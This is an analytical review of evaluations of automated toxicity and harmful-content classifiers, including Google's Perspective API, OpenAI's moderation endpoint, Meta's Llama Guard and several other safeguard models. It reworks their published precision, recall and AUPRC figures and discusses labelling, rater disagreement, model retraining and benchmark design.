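In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues reported a much larger test with new raters. They recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The raters judged 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, with five people rating each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The raters, like Perspective, were given the comments without the surrounding conversation.

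The researchers chose comments by their Perspective score and took more from the score ranges where raters in a pilot study had disagreed most, so they reported accuracy separately for each range. They counted a comment as toxic if its median human rating was "moderately toxic" or higher, and treated a score above 0.75 as Perspective's classification of the comment as toxic.

The last column of this table follows from the accuracy figures. Perspective labels every comment scoring below 0.7 "not toxic", so accuracy there is the share of comments that raters also considered acceptable. It labels every comment scoring above 0.8 "toxic", so accuracy there is the share that raters also considered toxic. Between 0.7 and 0.8, it labels some comments "toxic" and others "not toxic".

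| Perspective score | Share of sample | Accuracy | Toxic according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 5% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 5% | 93% | 7% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 10% | 85% | 15% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 15% | 81% | 19% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 15% | 76% | 24% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20% | 50% | – |
| 0.8–0.9 | 10% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 5% | 51% | 51% |

Perspective's scores track the raters' opinions, since the share of comments rated toxic rises steadily with the score. But Jigsaw interprets a score as the share of people who would find the comment toxic, and by that interpretation the scores are far too high. If nine in ten people considered a comment toxic, at least three of five raters would call it toxic about 99% of the time. Only 51% of the comments that scored above 0.9 were called toxic by at least three of five raters.

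Some of this gap comes from the threshold Kumar and colleagues chose for counting a comment as toxic. By their threshold, between 21% and 23% of the sample was toxic. If they had also counted comments with a median rating of "slightly toxic", the figure would have been 47%. Jigsaw doesn't specify how toxic a comment has to be in its interpretation of the score, so neither threshold is obviously right.

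The table also gives a rough idea of how many flags would be wrong on a real site. At a threshold of 0.8, the default in the comment software Talk, precision would be between 37% and 51% on a similar mix of tweets, Reddit comments and 4chan posts, depending on how many flagged comments scored above 0.9. Recall can't be calculated this way because it depends on how common each range of scores is in ordinary traffic.

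Kumar and colleagues then read 200 comments where Perspective's scores and the raters' scores were furthest apart. Of the 100 that Perspective scored too high, 82% contained profanity that the raters didn't mind, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Of the 100 that it scored too low, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, 17% were political messages and 9% were threats of violence or rape. Perspective also missed swearing written without spaces. One phrase scored 0.93 with normal spacing and 0.21 as a single word.

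These extreme cases don't show how common each kind of error is, but they suggest that Perspective relied heavily on particular words. Instagram's classifier, which warns users before they post an abusive comment, made the opposite kind of error. When the researchers posted comments to an account without followers, the classifier flagged only 41 of the 150 that raters had found very toxic and none of the 50 harmless ones.

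Kumar and colleagues also tried giving each rater a personal threshold. They asked raters whether they wanted to see each comment and looked for the threshold with the highest F1. With a single threshold for everyone, precision was 0.35 and accuracy 0.37. With personal thresholds, precision averaged 0.60 and accuracy 0.68, which they describe as an 86% improvement.

The improvement from personal thresholds is less impressive than it sounds. The shared threshold's precision of 0.35 and accuracy of 0.37 at the best F1 are only possible if it flagged nearly every comment. These figures also imply that flagging nothing would have been about 66% accurate, almost as accurate as using the personal thresholds. Kumar and colleagues also don't describe testing the personal thresholds on new comments, and a threshold that suits the few comments one person has rated may do worse on others. For 21.6%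 of the raters, the best threshold was 0, so Perspective could do no better for them than flag every comment.

### Hate speech and political abuse

Researchers often use Perspective to measure hate speech, for example to test whether a new platform rule has reduced it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reviewed studies of this kind in *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024) and found that none of those using an off-the-shelf classifier had checked how well it worked on their own data.

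Ofcom tested Perspective on HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab that people had labelled for hate speech and its targets. It compared Perspective with a model that the HateXplain team had trained on similar posts.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| HateXplain model | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

When Perspective flagged a post, it was right about as often as the HateXplain model, but it found only 13 of every 100 hateful posts. Ofcom doesn't state which Perspective attribute or threshold it used, and the result may depend heavily on both. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate speech, with some loss of precision. The HateXplain model also had an advantage because it was trained on posts from the same collection as the test posts, and Ofcom warns that Perspective might outperform it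 on other data.

Another of Ofcom's figures suggests that the threshold or categories varied within the analysis. Ofcom reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 between Perspective and the HateXplain model. But at the precision and recall in the table, Perspective flagged only about one sixth as many posts as the HateXplain model. Even if the HateXplain model had flagged all of those posts too, kappa could not have been above 0.29. The 0.39 must therefore have been calculated from different classifications than those behind the table.

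Gervais and colleagues (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective with human labels for political incivility in congressional tweets. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the low score. Flagging every tweet would score the same if a fifth of them were uncivil. Incivility and toxicity are different concepts, so the result is mainly a reason not to use one as a measure of the other. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective did very poorly at finding hate speech in real-world conditions, though better than academic models.

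Perspective also performs better for some groups than for others. Ofcom calculated ROC AUC separately for each target of hate speech and found that Perspective was worse at distinguishing hateful from normal posts about Hispanic people than about refugees. *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025), written with abuse of American politicians in mind, found significant differences in performance by gender and race. Such differences can distort research even if the classifier is good on average. If men and women received the same amount of abuse, but a classifier caught 80% of the abuse sent to men and only 40% of the abuse sent to women, women would seem to receive half as much.

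Nogara and colleagues (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The Hindi result predates Jigsaw's 2022 description of its new multilingual model, so it may no longer hold.

### Changes to the model and its closure

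Jigsaw has retrained Perspective several times, often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had chosen 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale and split each sentence into a prompt for the language model to continue and the original continuation.

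| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Whole sentences at 0.75 or above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although Pozzobon and colleagues report 49%. The text of the prompts had not changed, but about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way.

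The test can't show whether the new scores were better, because it didn't include new human ratings. The drop in scores is at least consistent with an improvement, since Kumar and colleagues had found that high scores were often false alarms. They collected their comments between December 2019 and August 2020, before the drop, so their figures describe an older version of Perspective. Raters might have been more likely to find a comment toxic if it still scored above 0.9 in 2023, but testing that would require human labels for comments scored at that time.

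Retraining Perspective is a particular problem for benchmarks that add results over months or years. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, had used Perspective to score text from 37 language models, but it kept the scores from when it first tested each model. Newer language models therefore had scores from a newer version of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the text in April 2023, only about six months after HELM began, the share of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved up or down the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

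They found similar effects in research on making language models less toxic. The developers of one method, UDDIA, had compared their results with older methods' scores copied from a previous paper. Rescoring reduced UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity over 25 attempts at each prompt from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' scores also fell, by enough that UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the published results.

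Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all texts at the same time and record the date, because users can't request an earlier version of Perspective and Jigsaw has told them that it can't announce every update. Rescoring doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores. HELM and RealToxicityPrompts use Perspective's output as the reference label, so a language model does well if it produces text that Perspective scores as acceptable, and neither benchmark tests how well those scores match human judgments.

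Researchers can rescore texts with Perspective only until it closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access in February 2026 and won't help users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still compare these scores with human labels after the closure, but they won't be able to score new comments or find out how earlier versions of Perspective would have scored the same texts.

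## OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Llama Guard: the developers' own figures

OpenAI and Meta have both published test results for their classifiers. Each company used reference labels based on its own content policy, so a high score mainly means that the classifier applies that policy the way the company's raters do. Neither company has reported how much its raters agree with one another.

### How OpenAI labelled its data

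OpenAI announced the moderation endpoint in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) and released a technical paper and a test set with it. The paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), describes a policy with five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The model also gives separate scores for sexual content involving minors, hate that includes threats, and graphic violence, for a total of eight scores.

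The policy also lists material that raters should not mark as harmful, such as sex education, neutral statements about a group and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. Some cases still depend on context that a rater may not have. "I will kill you" counts as violence under the policy, although Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the same words might be acceptable in fiction.

Raters found at least one kind of harm in 3.4% of texts randomly chosen from OpenAI's traffic, hate in 0.17% and threatening hate in 0.03%. A rater would therefore have to read nearly 600 random texts, on average, to find one hateful example.

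OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps to choose the texts that raters label next. Some texts were chosen at random, some because the model scored them above a threshold, and some because their scores were near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the selected texts were harmful, and the share with hate rose to 3.1%. After three rounds of about 2,000 new texts each, active learning had improved the model more than random selection had in every category. However, if the model confidently scores a harmful text as harmless, raters will see that text only if it is selected at random.

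Raters hired through vendors labelled the texts, and OpenAI's auditors checked samples of their work. For each category, the auditors took ten texts that raters had labelled harmful and ten that the model had scored above 0.5. They calculated the raters' F1, using the auditors' labels as the reference. Markov and colleagues chose F1 over accuracy because harm is so rare. But the check can't find harmful texts that both the rater and the model missed, because such texts would be in neither sample.

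OpenAI also looked for labelling mistakes by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half and using each model to score the other half. Auditors reviewed some of the texts where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the labels they reviewed were wrong, raters relabelled all the disputed texts. This catches careless errors, but only where the model disagrees with the label, so the corrections tend to bring the labels closer to the model's output. Markov and colleagues describe the procedure for training data, so it may not have affected the test set.

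OpenAI's audits regularly measured agreement between raters and its own staff, but the paper doesn't report the results, a kappa or alpha, or the number of raters per text. Markov and colleagues cite other research on disagreement, such as a 2016 study by Waseem in which agreement among the study's authors, amateur raters and experts on hate speech was only 14%. They also warn that majority votes can hide the views of minorities.

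### Results on OpenAI's test set

OpenAI couldn't publish its users' texts, so it built the public test set of 1,680 items from web pages and text generated by language models. The table gives AUPRC on this set for Perspective and OpenAI's first model, and the figures OpenAI later published for its 2024 model.

| Category | Perspective, 2022 | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.871 | 0.970 | 0.950 |
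| Sexual, involving minors | – | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate, threatening | – | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Harassment | 0.390 | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Harassment, threatening | – | – | 0.637 |
| Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Violence, graphic | – | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | – | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Self-harm, intent | – | – | 0.826 |
| Self-harm, instructions | – | – | 0.673 |
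| Illicit advice | – | – | 0.747 |
| Illicit advice, violent | – | – | 0.725 |

OpenAI's 2022 model beat Perspective in all four categories that Markov and colleagues could compare, but the two systems' categories matched only loosely. For sexual content, for example, the researchers used the highest of Perspective's scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation.

Perspective did better than OpenAI's model in four of five categories on comments that Jigsaw had collected and labelled. Its AUPRC for toxicity was 0.977, compared with 0.930 for OpenAI's model, even though OpenAI had trained its model on some of Jigsaw's data. Markov and colleagues conclude that a classifier's training and test labels need to follow the same definitions.

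The scores are also hard to compare across categories, because AUPRC depends on the share of harmful items and the paper doesn't give that share for each category. Graphic violence may score lower than sexual content partly because the test set contains fewer examples of it. Readers can check this by counting the labels in the released data.

The copy of the test set on Hugging Face, *openai moderation api evaluation*, gives each text a single yes-or-no label per category, or a blank where the label is unknown. It doesn't include individual raters' votes, so borderline items look the same as obvious ones. For example, in two of the short stories a woman considers ending her life and decides against it, but only one is labelled as self-harm. That story describes the moment in more detail, which may explain the difference, but a second rater could easily have labelled either story the other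 way.

### Synthetic examples and real traffic

Early versions of OpenAI's model gave high hate scores to some harmless phrases that named a group, including "black women". To correct this, OpenAI generated synthetic examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. The model could then learn that neither the insult nor the name of a group was enough on its own to make a sentence hateful.

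Markov and colleagues tested the effect on about 5,500 texts from OpenAI's traffic. They trained each version three times and reported the average AUPRC.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| All of these, plus 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

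The synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hate by 0.134, and the labelled texts from real traffic raised it by another 0.292. For self-harm, almost all of the improvement came from real traffic. For graphic violence, the synthetic examples made the result worse. Labels for the kind of text a classifier will be used on matter a lot, and public datasets were a poor substitute.

The figures may not be reliable to three decimal places. At the rates in OpenAI's random sample, 5,500 texts would include only about nine hateful ones and five about self-harm. OpenAI may have added more harmful texts to the validation set, but the paper doesn't describe how OpenAI chose the texts.

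### OpenAI's current model

*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a classifier based on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general language models. The classifier added the two categories for illicit advice and the ability to assess images. The AUPRC figures in the last column of the first table come from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which dates from June 2026 but reports tests from the model's release in September 2024.

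OpenAI refers readers to the 2022 test set for these results, but that set has labels for only eight of the thirteen categories. OpenAI doesn't explain who labelled the texts for the other five: threatening harassment, the two narrower self-harm categories and the two kinds of illicit advice.

The new model's AUPRC is higher in five of the eight older categories and slightly lower in the other three. It rose by more than 0.2 for harassment and graphic violence but barely changed for hate. If OpenAI used the original labels, the new model agrees with them much better in some categories. If it relabelled the texts under newer definitions, the two columns measure somewhat different things.

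The launch post also reports a test in 40 languages. The new model improved on the old one by 42% overall and did better in 98% of the languages, presumably 39 of the 40. The gain was 6.4-fold in Telugu, 5.6-fold in Bengali and 4.6-fold in Marathi. OpenAI measured performance by a weighted AUPRC, which can't exceed 1. If the gains are ratios of that measure, the old model scored at most 0.16 in Telugu, and the large gain mainly reflects its low starting score.

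The test was internal, and OpenAI doesn't say who labelled the texts or whether they were native speakers. It describes the test set as hard, so the absolute scores might be higher on ordinary messages.

OpenAI also claims that the new scores are calibrated, meaning that each score is the probability that the text violates the policy. If so, about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 should be violations. AUPRC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. OpenAI has published no calibration figures for the model.

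The 2026 document claims that the synthetic examples reduced bias to some degree and improved the model's performance. As evidence of better performance, it cites the rise in AUPRC from 0.417 to 0.551 in an earlier version. It gives no figure for the reduction in bias, and the AUPRC doesn't measure bias, because the score can rise without any reduction in false alarms about a particular group. The document also doesn't compare false-positive rates on harmless texts about different groups, which would test for bias directly.

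It also gives no precision or recall, so developers can't tell from it what share of the model's flags will be wrong or what share of harmful texts the model will miss. It reports no results for images either, although six categories accept them.

OpenAI still recommends the omni-moderation models for general use in its developer guide, and offers approved organisations a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. The guide warns that the general model may flag a chatbot's refusal if the refusal discusses harmful content. A developer who automatically blocks every flagged reply could therefore block safe refusals.

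### The first Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues tested the original Llama Guard on about 3,500 pairs of prompts and replies, a quarter of the collection that Meta's red team labelled. The red team labelled each prompt and each reply safe or unsafe and assigned it a category. Inan and colleagues write that they have "confidence in the quality of the labels", but they don't state how many people labelled each pair or how often those people agreed.

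The red team's policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Some of its rules were stricter than many people's idea of harm. For example, if a user expressed an intention to harm themselves, the policy classed a reply without links to health resources as unsafe, even if the reply was "entirely supportive".

Whether a text counted as unsafe also depended on the categories listed in the model's instructions. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the category a text violated from the instructions and relabeled the text "safe", to teach the model to judge only by the listed categories. A "safe" verdict therefore means that the text violates none of those categories, though it may still be harmful in some other way.

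Llama Guard did much better than OpenAI's and Perspective's classifiers of the time on Meta's own test set, but not on OpenAI's. The table gives AUPRC scores. ToxicChat, in the last row, is a collection of real users' chatbot prompts that none of the three developers had used for training.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
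| Meta's replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

About 48% of the prompts and 53% of the replies in Meta's collection were unsafe, so random scores would get an AUPRC near 0.5. Adding a few examples for each of OpenAI's categories to Llama Guard's instructions raised its AUPRC on OpenAI's test set to 0.872, above that of OpenAI's endpoint.

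Inan and colleagues also compared the classifiers at a fixed threshold of 0.5. These results are for Meta's prompts:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4 | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.389 |
| Perspective | 0.817 | 0.219 | 0.346 |

When OpenAI's classifier flagged a prompt, it was right about as often as Llama Guard, but it found only a quarter of the unsafe prompts. Much of this gap comes from differences between the two classifiers' policies. Criminal planning accounted for 58% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's collection, and OpenAI's endpoint had no category for illicit advice until 2024. The endpoint found 21% of the prompts about criminal planning and fewer than 1% of those about controlled substances. It would also have found more unsafe prompts at a lower threshold.

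Inan and colleagues prompted GPT-4, a general language model, to act as a classifier. It came much closer to Llama Guard's F1 without any training on the red team's labels. It flagged more of the unsafe prompts than Llama Guard did, but also raised more false alarms.

Results for the smaller categories are imprecise. The full collection contained only 89 prompts about self-harm, so a random quarter of it would contain about 22, and each one Llama Guard missed would lower its recall by four or five percentage points.

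### Llama Guard 4

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, from 2025, as the company's latest safeguard model. Its harm categories come mostly from a list by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Meta tested the model on chatbot replies and published its recall, false-positive rate and F1 score, along with the change in each from Llama Guard 3 (shown below in brackets, in percentage points).

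| Test | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% (+4) | 11% (−3) | 61% (+8) |
| Seven other languages | 43% (−2) | 3% (−1) | 51% (0) |
| Prompts with one image | 41% (+10) | 9% (0) | 38% (+8) |
| Prompts with several images | 61% (+20) | 9% (−1) | 52% (+17) |

Llama Guard 4 misses more than half of the harmful replies both in languages other than English and on prompts with one image. Its large gain over Llama Guard 3 on prompts with several images comes partly from the test design, because Llama Guard 3 could read only one image and received only the last.

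The test set is in-house, and Meta doesn't give its size, the share of harmful items, who labelled it or how much the raters agreed. Meta also omits comparisons with other companies' classifiers because those classifiers follow different policies. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the card for an earlier version, makes the same point.

Meta doesn't report precision either, but recall and F1 are enough to estimate it for the English results:

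precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.61 × 0.69 / (1.38 − 0.61) ≈ 0.55

On Meta's test set, about 45% of the flags on English replies would be wrong. The share of harmful replies, p, follows from the false-positive rate. The classifier correctly flags 0.69 × p of all replies and wrongly flags 0.11 × (1 − p), so precision is 55% when p is about 16%. The same calculation for Llama Guard 3, using the changes in the table, gives about 15%, and rounding in Meta's figures could explain the difference.

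These are estimates, because Meta averaged its English results over 13 categories with equal weight. Suppose a classifier had 50% precision in each of two categories, with recall of 100% in one and 40% in the other. Its average recall would be 70% and its average F1 about 56%. The formula would then give a precision of 46% rather than 50%.

Equal weighting also means that defamation, intellectual property and elections make up almost a quarter of the average. Meta warns that a classifier may need up-to-date facts to judge these three, so a service that rarely encounters them might get better results than the average suggests.

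### Precision when harm is rare

Harmful texts may make up a much smaller share of what a public chatbot receives than of Meta's test set. The next table shows how precision would change if Llama Guard 4 kept its English recall of 69% and false-positive rate of 11%. All the figures in the table are calculated from those two rates, not published by Meta.

| Share of harmful replies | Precision | Wrong flags for each correct one |
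|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.2 |
| 16% (estimate for Meta's test set) | 55% | 0.8 |
| 3.4% (as in OpenAI's random sample) | 18% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 6% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 159 |

If 1% of 100,000 replies were harmful, the classifier would flag 690 of the 1,000 harmful replies and 10,890 of the 99,000 harmless ones. A company that blocked every flagged reply would block about one harmless reply in nine. If moderators reviewed the flagged replies instead, they would read about 17 for each harmful one they found.

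The same effect explains much of the apparent decline in F1 on replies, from 88% for the first Llama Guard to 61% for Llama Guard 4. The first version's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 11%, the same as Llama Guard 4's, but more than half the replies in the first version's test set were unsafe. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, Llama Guard 4's recall and false-positive rate would give an F1 of 77%. The rest of the gap comes from its lower recall, which may reflect a harder test set or a broader policy.

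The false-positive rate could be much lower than 11% in a real chatbot's traffic. Developers often include harmless texts that resemble harmful ones in their tests, and ordinary questions about recipes or spreadsheets should cause fewer false alarms. But if 1% of replies were harmful and recall stayed the same, the rate would have to fall below about 0.7% for most flags to be correct.

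## The same classifiers on tests built by others

Outside researchers who test OpenAI's and Meta's classifiers use their own definitions of harm instead of the developers' policies. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells safety systems, compared 33 of them from 17 developers. They tested 24 of the systems on users' prompts and 23 on chatbot replies. Both tests included OpenAI's omni-moderation model and Llama Guard 4 but not Perspective.

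### How the BELLS-O items were chosen

The prompt set has 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 benign ones. The team wrote 300 of the harmful prompts by hand, took 420 from existing safety datasets and generated the other 380 with a language model that had no safety training. Two authors approved every prompt and reviewed their disagreements together. A harmful prompt had to be unambiguous, fit its category, show its intent clearly and involve harm to an identifiable person, group or institution. The benign prompts are everyday requests on varied topics. The team excluded borderline content from both the harmful and benign sets.

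The reply set has 1,000 harmful and 300 benign prompt-reply pairs. It excludes hate speech because hate speech prompts are mostly statements, and replies to them tend to agree without adding anything harmful. A language model wrote the harmful replies, with instructions to make them as harmful as possible. One author checked 200 of the harmful pairs, and the team checked all 300 benign ones. The accuracy of the labels on the other 800 harmful pairs therefore depends on whether the model followed its instructions.

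Synthetic prompts can favour some classifiers over others. In an early run, a small general-purpose model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful prompts. The team became suspicious because a modified Mistral model had written the synthetic ones. After another language model reworded those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

### Results for OpenAI and Meta

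The table gives recall, which Waibl and colleagues call the detection rate, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifier, included for comparison, had the highest recall on prompts.

| Classifier | Recall, prompts | False-positive rate, prompts | Recall, replies | False-positive rate, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 74.1% (71.4–76.6) | 2.3% | 69.9% (67.0–72.7) | 0.7% |
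| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% (67.6–73.0) | 2.0% | 82.3% (79.8–84.5) | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 94.9% (93.4–96.1) | 0.0% | 95.8% (94.4–96.9) | 0.0% |

Omni-moderation ranked 18th of 24 by recall on prompts and 22nd of 23 on replies, while Llama Guard 4 ranked 20th on both. Both classifiers' recall on prompts was within about 0.1 percentage points of its level in a run six months earlier.

Llama Guard 4 did better on these replies than on Meta's own English test, where its recall was 69% and its false-positive rate 11%. The replies' lack of borderline items probably explains much of the difference, although the two tests also cover different categories.

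The false-positive rates are less certain than the recall figures because there are only 300 benign prompts. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged six of them, or 2.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. On a service where 1% of prompts are harmful, about 26% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful at the measured false-positive rate, but that share could be anywhere from 14% to 44% within the interval. The test includes no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which would probably cause more false alarms.

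Recall also varies widely by category:

| Category | omni-moderation, prompts | omni-moderation, replies | Llama Guard 4, prompts | Llama Guard 4, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95% | 93% | 87% | 94% |
| Harm to minors | 95% | 79% | 87% | 96% |
| Cyberattacks | 90% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 88% | 84% | 77% | 95% |
| Self-harm | 87% | 84% | 64% | 89% |
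| Other illegal activities | 84% | 76% | 84% | 90% |
| Hate speech | 76% | – | 42% | – |
| Sexual content | 68% | 64% | 80% | 88% |
| Cheating, plagiarism and spam | 47% | 40% | 47% | 43% |
| Privacy | 46% | 72% | 69% | 85% |
| Manipulation, including fraud and misinformation | 38% | 32% | 50% | 53% |

Omni-moderation's scores range from 38% to 95% on prompts and from 32% to 93% on replies. Each figure is based on 100 items, so it could easily be nine points too high or too low.

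### What changes without borderline items

A classifier can score badly on a test with many borderline items even if its verdicts are as reasonable as a typical person's. Leaving those items out mostly rules out this explanation for a low score, because the remaining errors are ones nearly everyone would recognize, such as marking a clearly harmful prompt as safe.

Some borderline prompts will remain in a test even if two people must approve each prompt. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate prompts are borderline, with a vote share of 0.5, and the other 80 have a vote share of 0.95. If two reviewers judge independently and keep only the prompts they both call harmful, about 72 clear prompts and five borderline ones will remain. The borderline share falls from 20% to about 6.5%. A classifier that missed all the remaining borderline prompts but caught the rest would still have a recall above 93%. That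 much disagreement couldn't account for the 26% of harmful prompts that omni-moderation missed or the 30% that Llama Guard 4 missed.

Qwen3Guard's result supports the same conclusion. It matched the authors' labels on 95% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, which would be nearly impossible if many of the labels were arbitrary. But this doesn't prove that most people would agree with the labels, because Qwen3Guard and the labels could both reflect the same unusually strict standard.

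Some debatable items seem to remain. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. Counting it as acceptable would have lowered recall on prompts to 82.3%, so Qwen3Guard put about 139 of the 1,100 harmful prompts in this category. In one published example, a user wants to stay anonymous at a group sex event, and some people would see no harm in that. Waibl and colleagues didn't have independent raters label the items or measure agreement, so nobody knows how many prompts a larger panel would disagree on.

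The same choice makes the test less realistic, because real traffic includes borderline content. Waibl and colleagues expect such content to raise false-positive rates for every type of system.

### Policy, threshold or mistake

A classifier can miss a harmful item because its policy doesn't cover that kind of harm, because its threshold is too high, or because it scores the item wrongly. A developer can add a second classifier for the missing category or lower the threshold, but correcting wrong scores usually requires a better model.

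Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety is a clear case of policy mismatch. Its standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In a single run on the BELLS-O prompts, it caught 90% of hate speech, 93% of sexual content and 90% of self-harm, but only 13% of privacy violations and 7% of cyberattacks, which fall outside those categories. Its overall recall of 53% is a poor guide to its performance on either group.

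OpenAI's policy has the same problem to a lesser degree. It has no separate categories for privacy, manipulation or cheating, although its category for illicit advice partly overlaps with them. Those three categories account for about 169 of the 285 harmful prompts that omni-moderation missed. Without those categories, its recall would be 85% instead of 74%. Policy mismatch could therefore explain up to three fifths of the misses, but even 85% is well below the recall of the best systems.

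Two policies can also use the same name for different things. OpenAI has a category for sexual content, but omni-moderation missed 32% of the prompts in that category. The request for anonymity at a group sex event contains nothing explicit, so a classifier for sexual material could reasonably pass it.

Differences in threshold are harder to spot from a single pair of figures. A classifier with low recall and almost no false positives may simply have a high threshold. Qwen3Guard's recall changes by more than 12 points depending on how "controversial" verdicts are counted, without any change to the model. Classifiers with similar recall can also have opposite problems. Lakera Guard, a commercial classifier, caught 90% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 20% of benign ones.

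Llama Guard 4's 42% recall on hate speech looks more like misjudgment. Hate is a category in its policy, and omni-moderation caught 76% of the same prompts with a similar overall false-positive rate. However, the form of the prompts may have contributed. Most are not requests but hateful statements, such as a claim that wheelchair users fake their disability for sympathy. GPT-5.2, a general model told only to decide whether each prompt was harmful, caught just 64% of the hate speech prompts.

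Nearly every system also did worse on prompts hand-written for the test than on prompts from existing datasets, by a median of about 11 points, so the hand-written prompts were probably harder. Llama Guard 4 had the largest gap of the 24 systems, at 29 points. It caught 81% of the harmful prompts from existing datasets but only 52% of the hand-written ones. It may have been trained on some of the public datasets, or on similar texts, and a test made only of public prompts would not have revealed this weakness.

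### Harmful medical questions

A test that covers only one field can remove much of the policy mismatch. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, built a set of 1,100 harmful medical questions, with 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and drug-facilitated sexual assault. Language models drafted the questions, and people with medical backgrounds filtered and rewrote them over several rounds. To measure false positives, the team used 1,000 benign questions from a collection based on US medical licensing exams.

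| Classifier | Harmful questions blocked | Benign questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 506 of 1,100 (46.0%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 1,085 of 1,100 (98.6%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 1,044 of 1,100 (94.9%) | 53 of 1,000 (5.3%) |

The percentages for ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, are calculated from the counts Li and colleagues report, though their table gives its recall as 98.5%.

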